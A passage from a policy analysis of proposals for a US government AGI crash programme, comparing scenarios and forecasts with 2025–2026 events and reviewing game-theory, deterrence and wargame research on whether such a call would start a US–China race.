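| Trigger | Wide agreement that AGI is near, then a frightening demonstration or spy case | A model with strong hacking skills, the theft of its weights, and a leak about its loyalty | Fear of China in the 2024 call, then AI's hacking and code-breaking abilities in 2026 |
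| Legal means | Defence contracts or a joint venture, with money from Congress | A contract with growing conditions, and the Defense Production Act in reserve | Contracts, a blacklisting, voluntary testing and informal requests |
| Ownership | Possibly private in form | OpenBrain stays private, with officials on a management committee | Private, with a 5% stake in OpenAI on offer |
| Secrecy | Vetted researchers at a secure site | Clearances for all staff who work on the models, and wiretaps | Hidden government testing and proposed clearances for code-breaking research |
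| Rival labs | Merge into the project | Compete until the slowdown ending, when the government combines them | Compete freely, though the Pentagon excludes Anthropic |
| China | Steals American secrets and probably starts its own AGI effort | Nationalizes its AI research in 2026 and steals the leading model in 2027 | No known state AGI programme, but labs close behind and extracting capabilities from American models |

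#### Steps that have happened

Several steps came earlier than predicted. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to ask about an AGI Manhattan Project around 2026 or 2027, but the Commission proposed one in 2024. In *AI 2027*, the leading company first withholds a dangerous model from the public in January 2027, but Anthropic had already held back Mythos in the spring of 2026. The Pentagon had contracts with four frontier labs by July 2025, more than a year before it begins to expand its work with OpenBrain in the story.

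The private economy has also kept pace with the scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues projected worldwide AI investment of $1 trillion in 2026, close to the figure Epoch AI reported in May. They projected revenue of $35 billion for OpenBrain over the whole year, and Anthropic earned nearly half of that in the third quarter alone. Dubach found that most of Aschenbrenner's predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course by May 2026. Aschenbrenner had expected, for example, that AI would master a test of graduate-level science within a generation or two of models. The best score was about 60% when he wrote and has since risen to 94%.

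In two cases the government took a small step in the direction the writers expected. The NSA's proposed clearances resemble those in *AI 2027*, but they would cover one field of research rather than a whole company. According to a summary from Fudan University, a national security memorandum that Trump signed on 5 June 2026 limits suppliers' freedom to interrupt, degrade or change the models they provide for national security work without the government's knowledge and approval. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's contract grows in much the same way, leaving the company private but less free to decide what its product does.

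#### Steps that have not happened

The clearest miss in *AI 2027* is its forecast that China would nationalize AI research in mid-2026. By March 2026, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave this only a 9% chance of happening by the end of the year. The miss matters because fear of a centralized Chinese effort drives many of the American decisions in the scenario.

The government has also moved away from the alliance Aschenbrenner predicted, in which democracies would share the work and keep advanced chips from China. According to Dubach, the administration scrapped a rule limiting worldwide chip exports in May 2025, and in December Trump said Nvidia could sell powerful chips to China if the government received 25% of the revenue. His willingness to sell a rival the chips needed to build AGI suggests that he does not expect AGI to decide a war.

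No company has OpenBrain's lead either. The story depends on one lab being so far ahead that the government has to work with it. In reality, Hegseth could exclude Anthropic and keep buying from its competitors. As long as several labs are about equally advanced, officials have less reason to join any one company's management.

#### Steps that are not yet due

Aschenbrenner's window for the project opened in late 2026 and runs through 2028. The merger, the secure site and the trillions from Congress could still arrive on time, although Congress has shown no sign of providing money on that scale. *AI 2027* places the memo on nationalization, the stolen weights, the company-wide clearances and the joint committee in 2027. By July 2025, its median date for an AI that codes better than the best humans had moved back by about a year and a half. The political events may slip too if their timing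 depends on AI progress.

Dubach is right to call his own verdict on the politics provisional. He also overstates the proposal in Aschenbrenner's chapter by describing it as the largest peacetime nationalization in American history. Aschenbrenner said a contract or joint venture would be enough. But the Pentagon's contracts do not meet even this looser standard, because they leave the labs separate and do not give the government command over their research.

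Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that in March 2026, after Hegseth had threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, Sam Altman said he felt the threat of nationalization "behind a lot of the questions" people asked him. His remark is evidence that people in the industry took the possibility seriously, but it isn't evidence of what the administration planned.

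### What forecasters expect

Forecasting sites have hosted several different questions about a government AGI project. Metaculus combines its users' predictions. Manifold users trade shares in an outcome, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability.

| Question | Source and date | People | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched? | Metaculus, December 2024 | 71 | Median of May 2028 |
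| The same | Metaculus, October 2025 | 89 | Median of November 2027 |
| The same | Metaculus, July 2026 | 91 | Median of February 2028 |
| "Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029? | Manifold, December 2024 | 38 | 40% |
| The same | Manifold, January 2025 | 42 | 35% |
| US government control of any US AI company or project before 2029? | Metaculus, autumn 2025 | 82 | 20% |
| The same | Metaculus, June 2026 | 111 | 23% |
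| Will the group that develops the first AGI be part of a government project? | Metaculus, October 2025 | 94 | 11% |
| Public AI "Manhattan Project" in the US or China by 2027? | Manifold, April 2026 | 7 | 42% |

The forecasts differ mostly because they are based on different questions. Manifold's question about a project before 2029 uses conditions from Aschenbrenner's essay, including that at least 200 researchers move to a secure site. The 2026 Manifold question counts any single government AI project worth $10 billion or more, in either country, whether or not it aims at AGI. Genesis would probably fail even that easier test, since its $5 billion in pledges is spread across many agencies and hundreds of awards. The 42% deserves little weight anyway, because it comes from only seven traders.

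The Metaculus question about a Manhattan or Apollo project was still open in July 2026, eight months after Trump compared Genesis to the Manhattan Project, so Metaculus had apparently not accepted Genesis as a project toward AGI. The median date has moved by only a few months in either direction since the Commission reported, but the range is very wide. In December 2024 forecasters put the middle half of the probability between October 2025 and December 2038, and gave an 18.5% chance that no such project would begin before 2050. By July 2026 the early end of that range was 10 July 2026. Forecasters were therefore putting a quarter of the probability on dates that had passed or were about to, which suggests that some had not updated their predictions.

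The Metaculus figures suggest that a large public project is more likely than a government takeover. Forecasters put even odds on a Manhattan or Apollo-style project by February 2028, but only a 23% chance on government control of any AI company or project by the end of 2028. Different people answered the two questions, so the comparison is rough. The 11% estimate is lower still, perhaps because forecasters expect a private lab to reach AGI before any government does. The estimate for government control rose by only three percentage points between the two readings, even though the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic occurred between them.

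*USG Role in Advanced AI Development* breaks the possibilities down further. Its forecasters gave an average 28% chance that a US government-led project would build and acquire a specified level of advanced AI, which the study labels AIR-10. Subject experts gave 40%. The participants were very unsure, with an average 90% range of 11% to 61%. They also estimated the chance of each form the project might take:

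- a consortium led by the government: 14%
- a single private contractor: 9%
- a government laboratory: 4%
- a nationalized company: 4%
- a private company under legal compulsion: 3%

The consortium and the contractor make up about two-thirds of the total. Participants therefore thought that if the government led a successful project, it would most likely hire or organize companies, as Aschenbrenner expects, rather than buy or seize them. They gave a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control such a project and a 54% chance that a civilian department such as Energy would.

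These forecasts are not fully independent of the scenarios. ChristianWilliams (2025), in *Forecast AI 2027*, announced a Metaculus tournament based on that story one day after the question about government control opened. A popular scenario can lead people to ask about its events and to take them more seriously. Some markets have also given high figures that are hard to interpret because nationalization can mean very different things to traders. In February 2025, one on Manifold put the chance that a top American lab would be nationalized by 2030 at 42%, higher than the chance other traders had given the previous month to an AGI project before 2029. To reduce this ambiguity, Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* separates "hard" nationalization, which requires majority ownership or comprehensive control, from a softer version.

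### Who pays, owns and commands in the scenarios

The official calls are closest to the scenarios on money and ownership. The Commission and Aschenbrenner both want Congress to pay companies through contracts, and in Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario the Pentagon does so on top of private investment. All three allow the companies to keep private shareholders. Aschenbrenner expects trillions of dollars in spending, while the Commission named no figure.

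The official calls differ from the scenarios and forecasts over how much control the government would have. Aschenbrenner wants a government chain of command over superintelligence, and in *AI 2027* officials help to manage the leading lab. The Commission's proposal would not give officials authority over the labs' research, and neither does Trump's Genesis order. Neither document provides for merging rival labs or confining their researchers to a secure site.

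The government's conduct in 2026 resembles the scenarios, especially *AI 2027*, more closely than its formal proposals do. Officials examined unreleased models, asked labs to stop certain research and proposed clearances for privately funded work, all without announcing an AGI project. Like the officials in the scenarios, they were reacting to particular dangers, but they made demands of several competing companies and had not joined the management of any of them.

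## Whether calling for a crash programme starts a race

Congress never funded the programme the Commission proposed in 2024, so nobody knows how China would have responded to it. Researchers have studied the question with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and with wargames in which people play the part of governments or their advisers. Their work suggests that a public call can start a race, but only under certain conditions.

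### The argument for starting first

Supporters of a crash programme think whoever builds AGI first will stay ahead. On this view, starting too early wastes money, but starting too late could leave a country at its rival's mercy. Aschenbrenner expected states with superintelligence to have "complete dominance" over those without it.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, models this reasoning as a game. Two states each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one speeds up, the slower state's chance falls to *x*, which is less than half. A crash programme on either side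 also imposes an expected loss *c* on both, because a disaster would hurt everyone.

Suppose that being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 20, and that a state that holds back while its rival races still has a one-in-five chance of being first. Suppose also that if either state launches a crash programme, there is a 5% chance of a disaster that reduces each state's payoff by 200, so each has an expected loss of 10. In the table, the first number in each pair is our payoff and the second is the rival's.

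| | Rival holds back | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 60, 60 | 26, 74 |
| We launch | 74, 26 | 50, 50 |

If the rival holds back, we get 74 by launching and 60 by holding back. If the rival launches, we get 50 by launching and 26 by holding back. Launching is better either way, so both states launch and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With these numbers, a public call for a crash programme does not cause the race, because the rival would have launched anyway.

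### How the risk of disaster changes the game

If the chance of disaster rises to 20%, the expected cost rises to 40 and the payoffs change.

| | Rival holds back | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 60, 60 | −4, 44 |
| We launch | 44, −4 | 20, 20 |

A state now does better by holding back if its rival holds back (60 rather than 44), but it still does better by launching if its rival launches (20 rather than −4). Both mutual restraint and a race are therefore stable, and each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and other writers call it a trust dilemma.

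The change happens when *c* exceeds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is what a state gains by racing against a restrained rival, before counting the risk. Here that gain is 0.3 × 80, or 24, and *c* reaches 24 when the chance of disaster is 12%. Above 12%, a state will hold back only if it has some confidence that its rival will too.

| Chance of disaster if either launches | How sure a state must be that its rival will hold back |
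|---|---|
| 5% | It launches however sure it is |
| 20% | More than 60% |
| 30% | More than 40% |
| 60% | More than 20% |

Suppose both governments put the chance of disaster at 20%, and Chinese leaders think the United States is 70% likely to hold back. Their best choice is then to hold back too. If an American call for a crash programme lowers their estimate to 50%, their best choice is to launch their own, even though their goals haven't changed. American officials would then see a Chinese programme and conclude that they had been right to worry. A call can start a race in this way only if both sides already consider racing quite dangerous.

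The game assumes that the chance of disaster is the same with one crash programme as with two, so joining a race adds no risk. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong. With the numbers above, a state would hold back even against a racing rival if its own programme added more than 12 percentage points to the chance of disaster.

They also built a version in which AGI may arrive in any round, and both states earn something from ordinary AI until it does. At the earlier 5% risk, launching against a restrained rival gains 14. If each round is a year and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, restraint can last as long as it earns about 1.6 a year more than racing would. If the chance is 50%, restraint must earn 14 a year more. A government that persuades its rival that AGI is close therefore makes restraint harder, whatever it says about its own plans.

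In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states choosing whether to race or pause. One state can start ahead of the other, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both governments regard losing control as bad enough, they both pause. If they regard it as less serious, both may race, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up. A race is most likely when the two are nearly level, as American and Chinese labs roughly were in 2026. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause more attractive, because neither side can be confident of winning.

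They argue that a pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. In a 2023 YouGov poll, for example, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. But their model depends on what governments believe, and polls and open letters are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the beliefs behind a race are also reasons to avoid one. They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. This would require superintelligence to arrive suddenly, since rivals could match gradual progress, and to overcome nuclear deterrence. They also assume that governments understand all this and put their own survival first.

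On these assumptions, a nuclear-armed rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence. The rival might attack the data centres before the project finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the conflict limited. If the project survived, its managers could lose control of the system, because a sudden leap leaves little time to develop safeguards. If they kept control, a few people would have decisive power over other Americans as well as foreign states, which could destroy the democracy the project was meant to protect.

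Secrecy would not solve the problem. The American lead would disappear if foreign spies could steal the research, and a rival would have more reason to attack if they could not.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. (Read in the usual order, their table reverses the last two figures, but their text makes the meaning clear.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. This is why they think inspections could be "far from perfect" and still work. In the game above, with a 20% chance of disaster, a state had to be 60% confident that its rival would hold back. The thresholds differ only because the two games use different payoffs, which are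 illustrative in both cases.

They also give an example in which their conclusion does not follow automatically. In it, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival would build it, and would hold back only if inspections or diplomacy brought the chance of China building it below 10%.

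Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because they think a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites could see and that would differ from civilian AI facilities. Satellites could still see the data centres, but the distinction from civilian facilities is weaker in 2026 because private companies now use their chips both to train frontier models and to serve customers. An inspector who found a huge data centre would have trouble telling whether it was training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions.

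Other critics reject the idea that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Roussel and colleagues say the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise important challenges to it. If these critics are right, a rival has less reason to attack and the United States has less reason to race. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish superintelligence from AGI, which might benefit a country mainly through wide use in its economy. Their argument therefore applies most clearly to the stricter half of the Commission's definition, a system that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task.

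### Would a rival sabotage the project?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) criticizes the Commission's proposal by name. Dan Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that China would try to disable a US project before it produced a system that could dominate China or escape everyone's control.

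*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a project that goes well beyond the Commission's text. It imagines a compound in the American desert, visible to satellites, where top researchers pursue a "strategic monopoly" with chips the government has diverted under the Defense Production Act. The Commission did ask for priority on AI supplies, but it mentioned neither a compound nor a monopoly. The paper's criticism fits Aschenbrenner's project better. Still, its warning may be right despite the exaggeration, because Chinese planners might also assume the worst about a programme "dedicated to racing".

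Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that feared a rival's project could start by spying on it, then use insiders or hackers to covertly sabotage the training. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling or power systems, and finally strike the data centres with missiles. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. Since each state knows that the others can sabotage or attack its project, none should dare to bid openly for dominance.

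They think this situation already exists, but that governments should maintain it by making clear which acts would provoke which response, building data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections so that nobody attacks ordinary commercial AI by mistake. They doubt that a voluntary halt would work, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it. Katzke and Futerman trust agreements more, but both groups think an open race would be dangerous.

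Hendrycks and colleagues also compare the risks that competing states might accept with the limit Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. A state in the first game above would race at any risk of disaster below 12%.

Their analogy with nuclear deterrence has weaknesses. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a dangerous training run may look like any other, so a government would have to guess when its rival had gone too far. It would also have to convince a nuclear-armed rival that it was willing to bomb the rival's data centres. A threat of quiet sabotage is more credible, but sabotage might delay a project by only a few months. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

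In the first game in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the United States and China choose to sabotage each other, although both would grow fastest by cooperating. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, expect the threat of sabotage to prevent a race. The possibility of powerful new weapons or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry in Root's game worse. Cooperation becomes possible once he adds shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

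If deterrence is as unreliable as these objections suggest, an American project might escape attack. But the two sides would also be more likely to misjudge each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

### Evidence from wargames

In the wargame Intelligence Rising, players represent governments and technology companies competing to build radically transformative AI. There are typically four teams, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which lasted almost 200 hours in total.

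Katzke and Futerman cite the game as evidence that a state that falls behind may attack. In it, companies usually aligned with their own country's government, and the losing side often used force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Theft of models or research was among the most common events in every game, which supports their warning that a lead can disappear. Teams also often reached transformative AI at the same time, so there was no single winner.

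These findings come from what the game's three lead facilitators recalled when an independent expert questioned them in a structured way. The facilitators did not count how often each outcome occurred. The game's designers also wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and players may take bolder military action when no real lives are at stake. Most importantly for the Commission's proposal, the game begins with a race already under way, so it can suggest how a race might go but can't show whether an official call would start one.

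A RAND exercise called Two Moonshots comes closer to testing that. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions in which participants advised an American president. They first learned from intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have crossed a threshold for AGI and asked for government support.

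The participants disagreed about whether to race. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. Participants who thought the first mover would gain a large advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing normal government procedures. Many recommended investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving labs access to classified data.

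The exercise suggests that news of a foreign crash programme can push officials towards racing, but that their response depends on what they already believe about AI. Chinese officials might react differently to an American programme. The participants also had to judge whether the claims about AGI were true, which a real government would find at least as hard.

### Is there a clear path to AGI?

The Manhattan Project began when physicists already knew roughly how a bomb would work. Levin and Maas point out that even if the United States had spent 40% of its economic output on nuclear weapons in 1932, it probably would not have had a bomb by 1935. Nobody had yet divided the problem into tasks such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives, so officials would not have known what to buy.

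Levin and Maas use a problem's "surface area" to mean how easily many people can work on different parts of it at once. When the surface area is small, progress depends on a few theoretical discoveries, perhaps in a fixed order, and extra money does little to speed them up. The surface area grows as researchers identify more separate tasks. The "runway" begins when the surface area is large enough for a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to solve the problem within a few years. Starting sooner wastes money. From 1983 to 1993, the Pentagon's research agency spent about $100 million a year on machine intelligence, and Levin and Maas think it misjudged how close the goal was.

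They propose six signs that the runway is near. No published assessment establishes the status of all six in 2026, but evidence from earlier sections gives a rough answer.

| Sign | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Researchers can list the tasks that remain | Weak, since they still disagree about what AGI is |
| They can predict what extra money, data and computing will achieve | Partial: Berg and Ho could estimate the computing a project would buy, but not whether it would produce AGI |
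| Progress depends more on equipment than on new discoveries | Fairly strong, judging by spending on chips and data centres |
| Teams can try several approaches at once | Fairly strong, with several frontier labs at work |
| Experiments give quick results | Mixed: many software tests are fast, but large training runs can take months |
| Well-informed organizations behave as if the path is clear | Strong for companies, weak for governments |

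The last sign has changed most since 2020, when Levin and Maas thought the runway was probably still some way off, partly because investors were not yet spending heavily on AI labs. Investors are now spending heavily on them. They could be wrong about AGI, or could expect good returns without it, but their behaviour no longer suggests that the runway is far away.

Evidence that the path to AGI is short makes a crash programme look more likely to work, but it also weakens the case for the government to run one. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that large companies were already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". The government would add most if it could supply something the labs lacked, such as classified data or protection from spies.

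Levin and Maas also advise watching for governments that suddenly become more nationalistic about AI research or put unexplained money into companies, because such governments may know that the runway has begun. Chinese officials who follow that advice could take an American call as a sign that Washington has secret evidence, even if the call rests on none, and might start their own sprint to be safe. The Commission published no evidence that AGI was near, so foreign readers had to guess whether it had any.

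### Nuclear analogies and the case for keeping options open

Before the Commission reported, some people who knew the nuclear programme well had criticised the analogy with the bomb. Daniel Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, wrote in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024) that it "breaks down rather quickly", though he still thought that institutions left over from the Manhattan Project could help with AI. The Genesis Mission later used those institutions for science without adopting the wartime project's single goal.

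Gibbons argued in September 2026 that analysts had neglected three parts of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons: who commands the technology, how safety works, and the idea of a Manhattan Project. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone. The heads of frontier labs have similar personal power over model releases, but the harm comes later, when other people misuse the models, perhaps to make biological weapons or attack power grids. She quotes two experts who found nothing in the nuclear field comparable to releasing a powerful, general-purpose model to the public.

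Gibbons's point about command also applies to a national project. Taking AGI away from company executives and giving it to the president could still leave one person in control. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, and Gibbons notes that some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to their use. A government AGI project would need similar checks if its purpose was to avoid relying on one person's judgement. She wants the government to have more time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, but a programme dedicated to racing would probably leave it less.

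According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 473*, RAND's 2026 "Freedom of Action" strategy also starts from the premise that nobody knows which approach is best, so it advises the United States to prepare for several possible futures. It recommends investing in AI safety, monitoring frontier development at home and abroad, developing ways to verify agreements, modernizing security agencies, helping citizens and companies cope with disruption, and having emergency plans ready.

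RAND compares seven strategies, ranging from a verified worldwide halt to letting markets develop AI with few limits. "Dominance", in which the United States leads and suppresses its rivals, is the closest to Aschenbrenner's project. According to Clark, RAND thinks this may be sensible if one country can gain a decisive advantage and the United States can keep it. The choice of strategy also depends on how soon AI becomes too dangerous, whether people can live safely alongside advanced systems, and whether governments can restrain or suppress each other's programmes.

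Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks current American policy is closest to acceleration, and compares it to improving a car's engine while neglecting the brakes. This is a little unfair to the government, which had begun testing frontier models by then, but its budget for that testing was tiny compared with private investment in making AI more capable.

Keeping options open has risks too. If AGI is near and the first mover's advantage is permanent, a government that spends two years preparing may lose the option it most wanted to keep. Rivals may also mistake preparation for a crash programme, since both involve monitoring foreign labs and drawing up emergency plans. But most of RAND's measures would still be useful if the government later chose a crash programme, whereas a failed race might leave no chance to try anything else. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy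 for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI rather than to win the race or slow it.

### What models cannot settle

The size of the first mover's advantage has a large effect on the games but is very hard to estimate. Raising the value of second place from 20 to 80 lowers the chance of disaster at which racing stops being the automatic choice from 12% to 3%. A country might do well in second place by copying the leader or by using AI more widely. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the contest as a marathon to spread AI through the economy. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and might sometimes fail. Neither view rules out a sudden military breakthrough, for which there is no precedent.

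It's also impossible to learn from a model what Chinese leaders believe. CNAS found that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but described China's approach as a "messy" mixture in which AGI is less central than it is in Silicon Valley. AGI's rising priority could be a response to American investment, to the Commission's call, or to progress in AI. The public evidence isn't enough to tell these causes apart.

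Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same level of risk. If they don't, the less worried one can start a race by itself. Suppose American leaders put the chance of disaster at 5% and Chinese leaders put it at 20%. With the payoffs used earlier, the United States launches a crash programme regardless of what China does, and China launches one in response, although it would have preferred mutual restraint.

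### Command, ownership and secrecy in the models

Abraham and colleagues assume that each government can set the pace of its country's AI development. The US government could launch its own programme, but under present law it has no clear power to make frontier labs slow down. If it decided against a crash programme, China might therefore see little restraint while private American companies spend close to $1 trillion a year. An official call for a programme can also change only so much, because much of what would alarm a rival is happening without one.

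A government that wanted to promise restraint would need the power to stop domestic labs, which is a form of state direction, but it would not need to own them. The promise would have to cover every domestic lab capable of frontier training, whoever funded it. In the Intelligence Rising games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that cooperation usually came only after governments intervened, either through partnerships with companies or through nationalization. Partnerships were easier in the United States, and nationalization was easier in China.

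Secrecy like the wartime project's would be a handicap in most of these models. Governments can't build trust without some way to check each other's work, and Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections even in a standoff based on threats. A country would still need to hide its model weights and technical methods from thieves while letting a rival see how large its training runs were.
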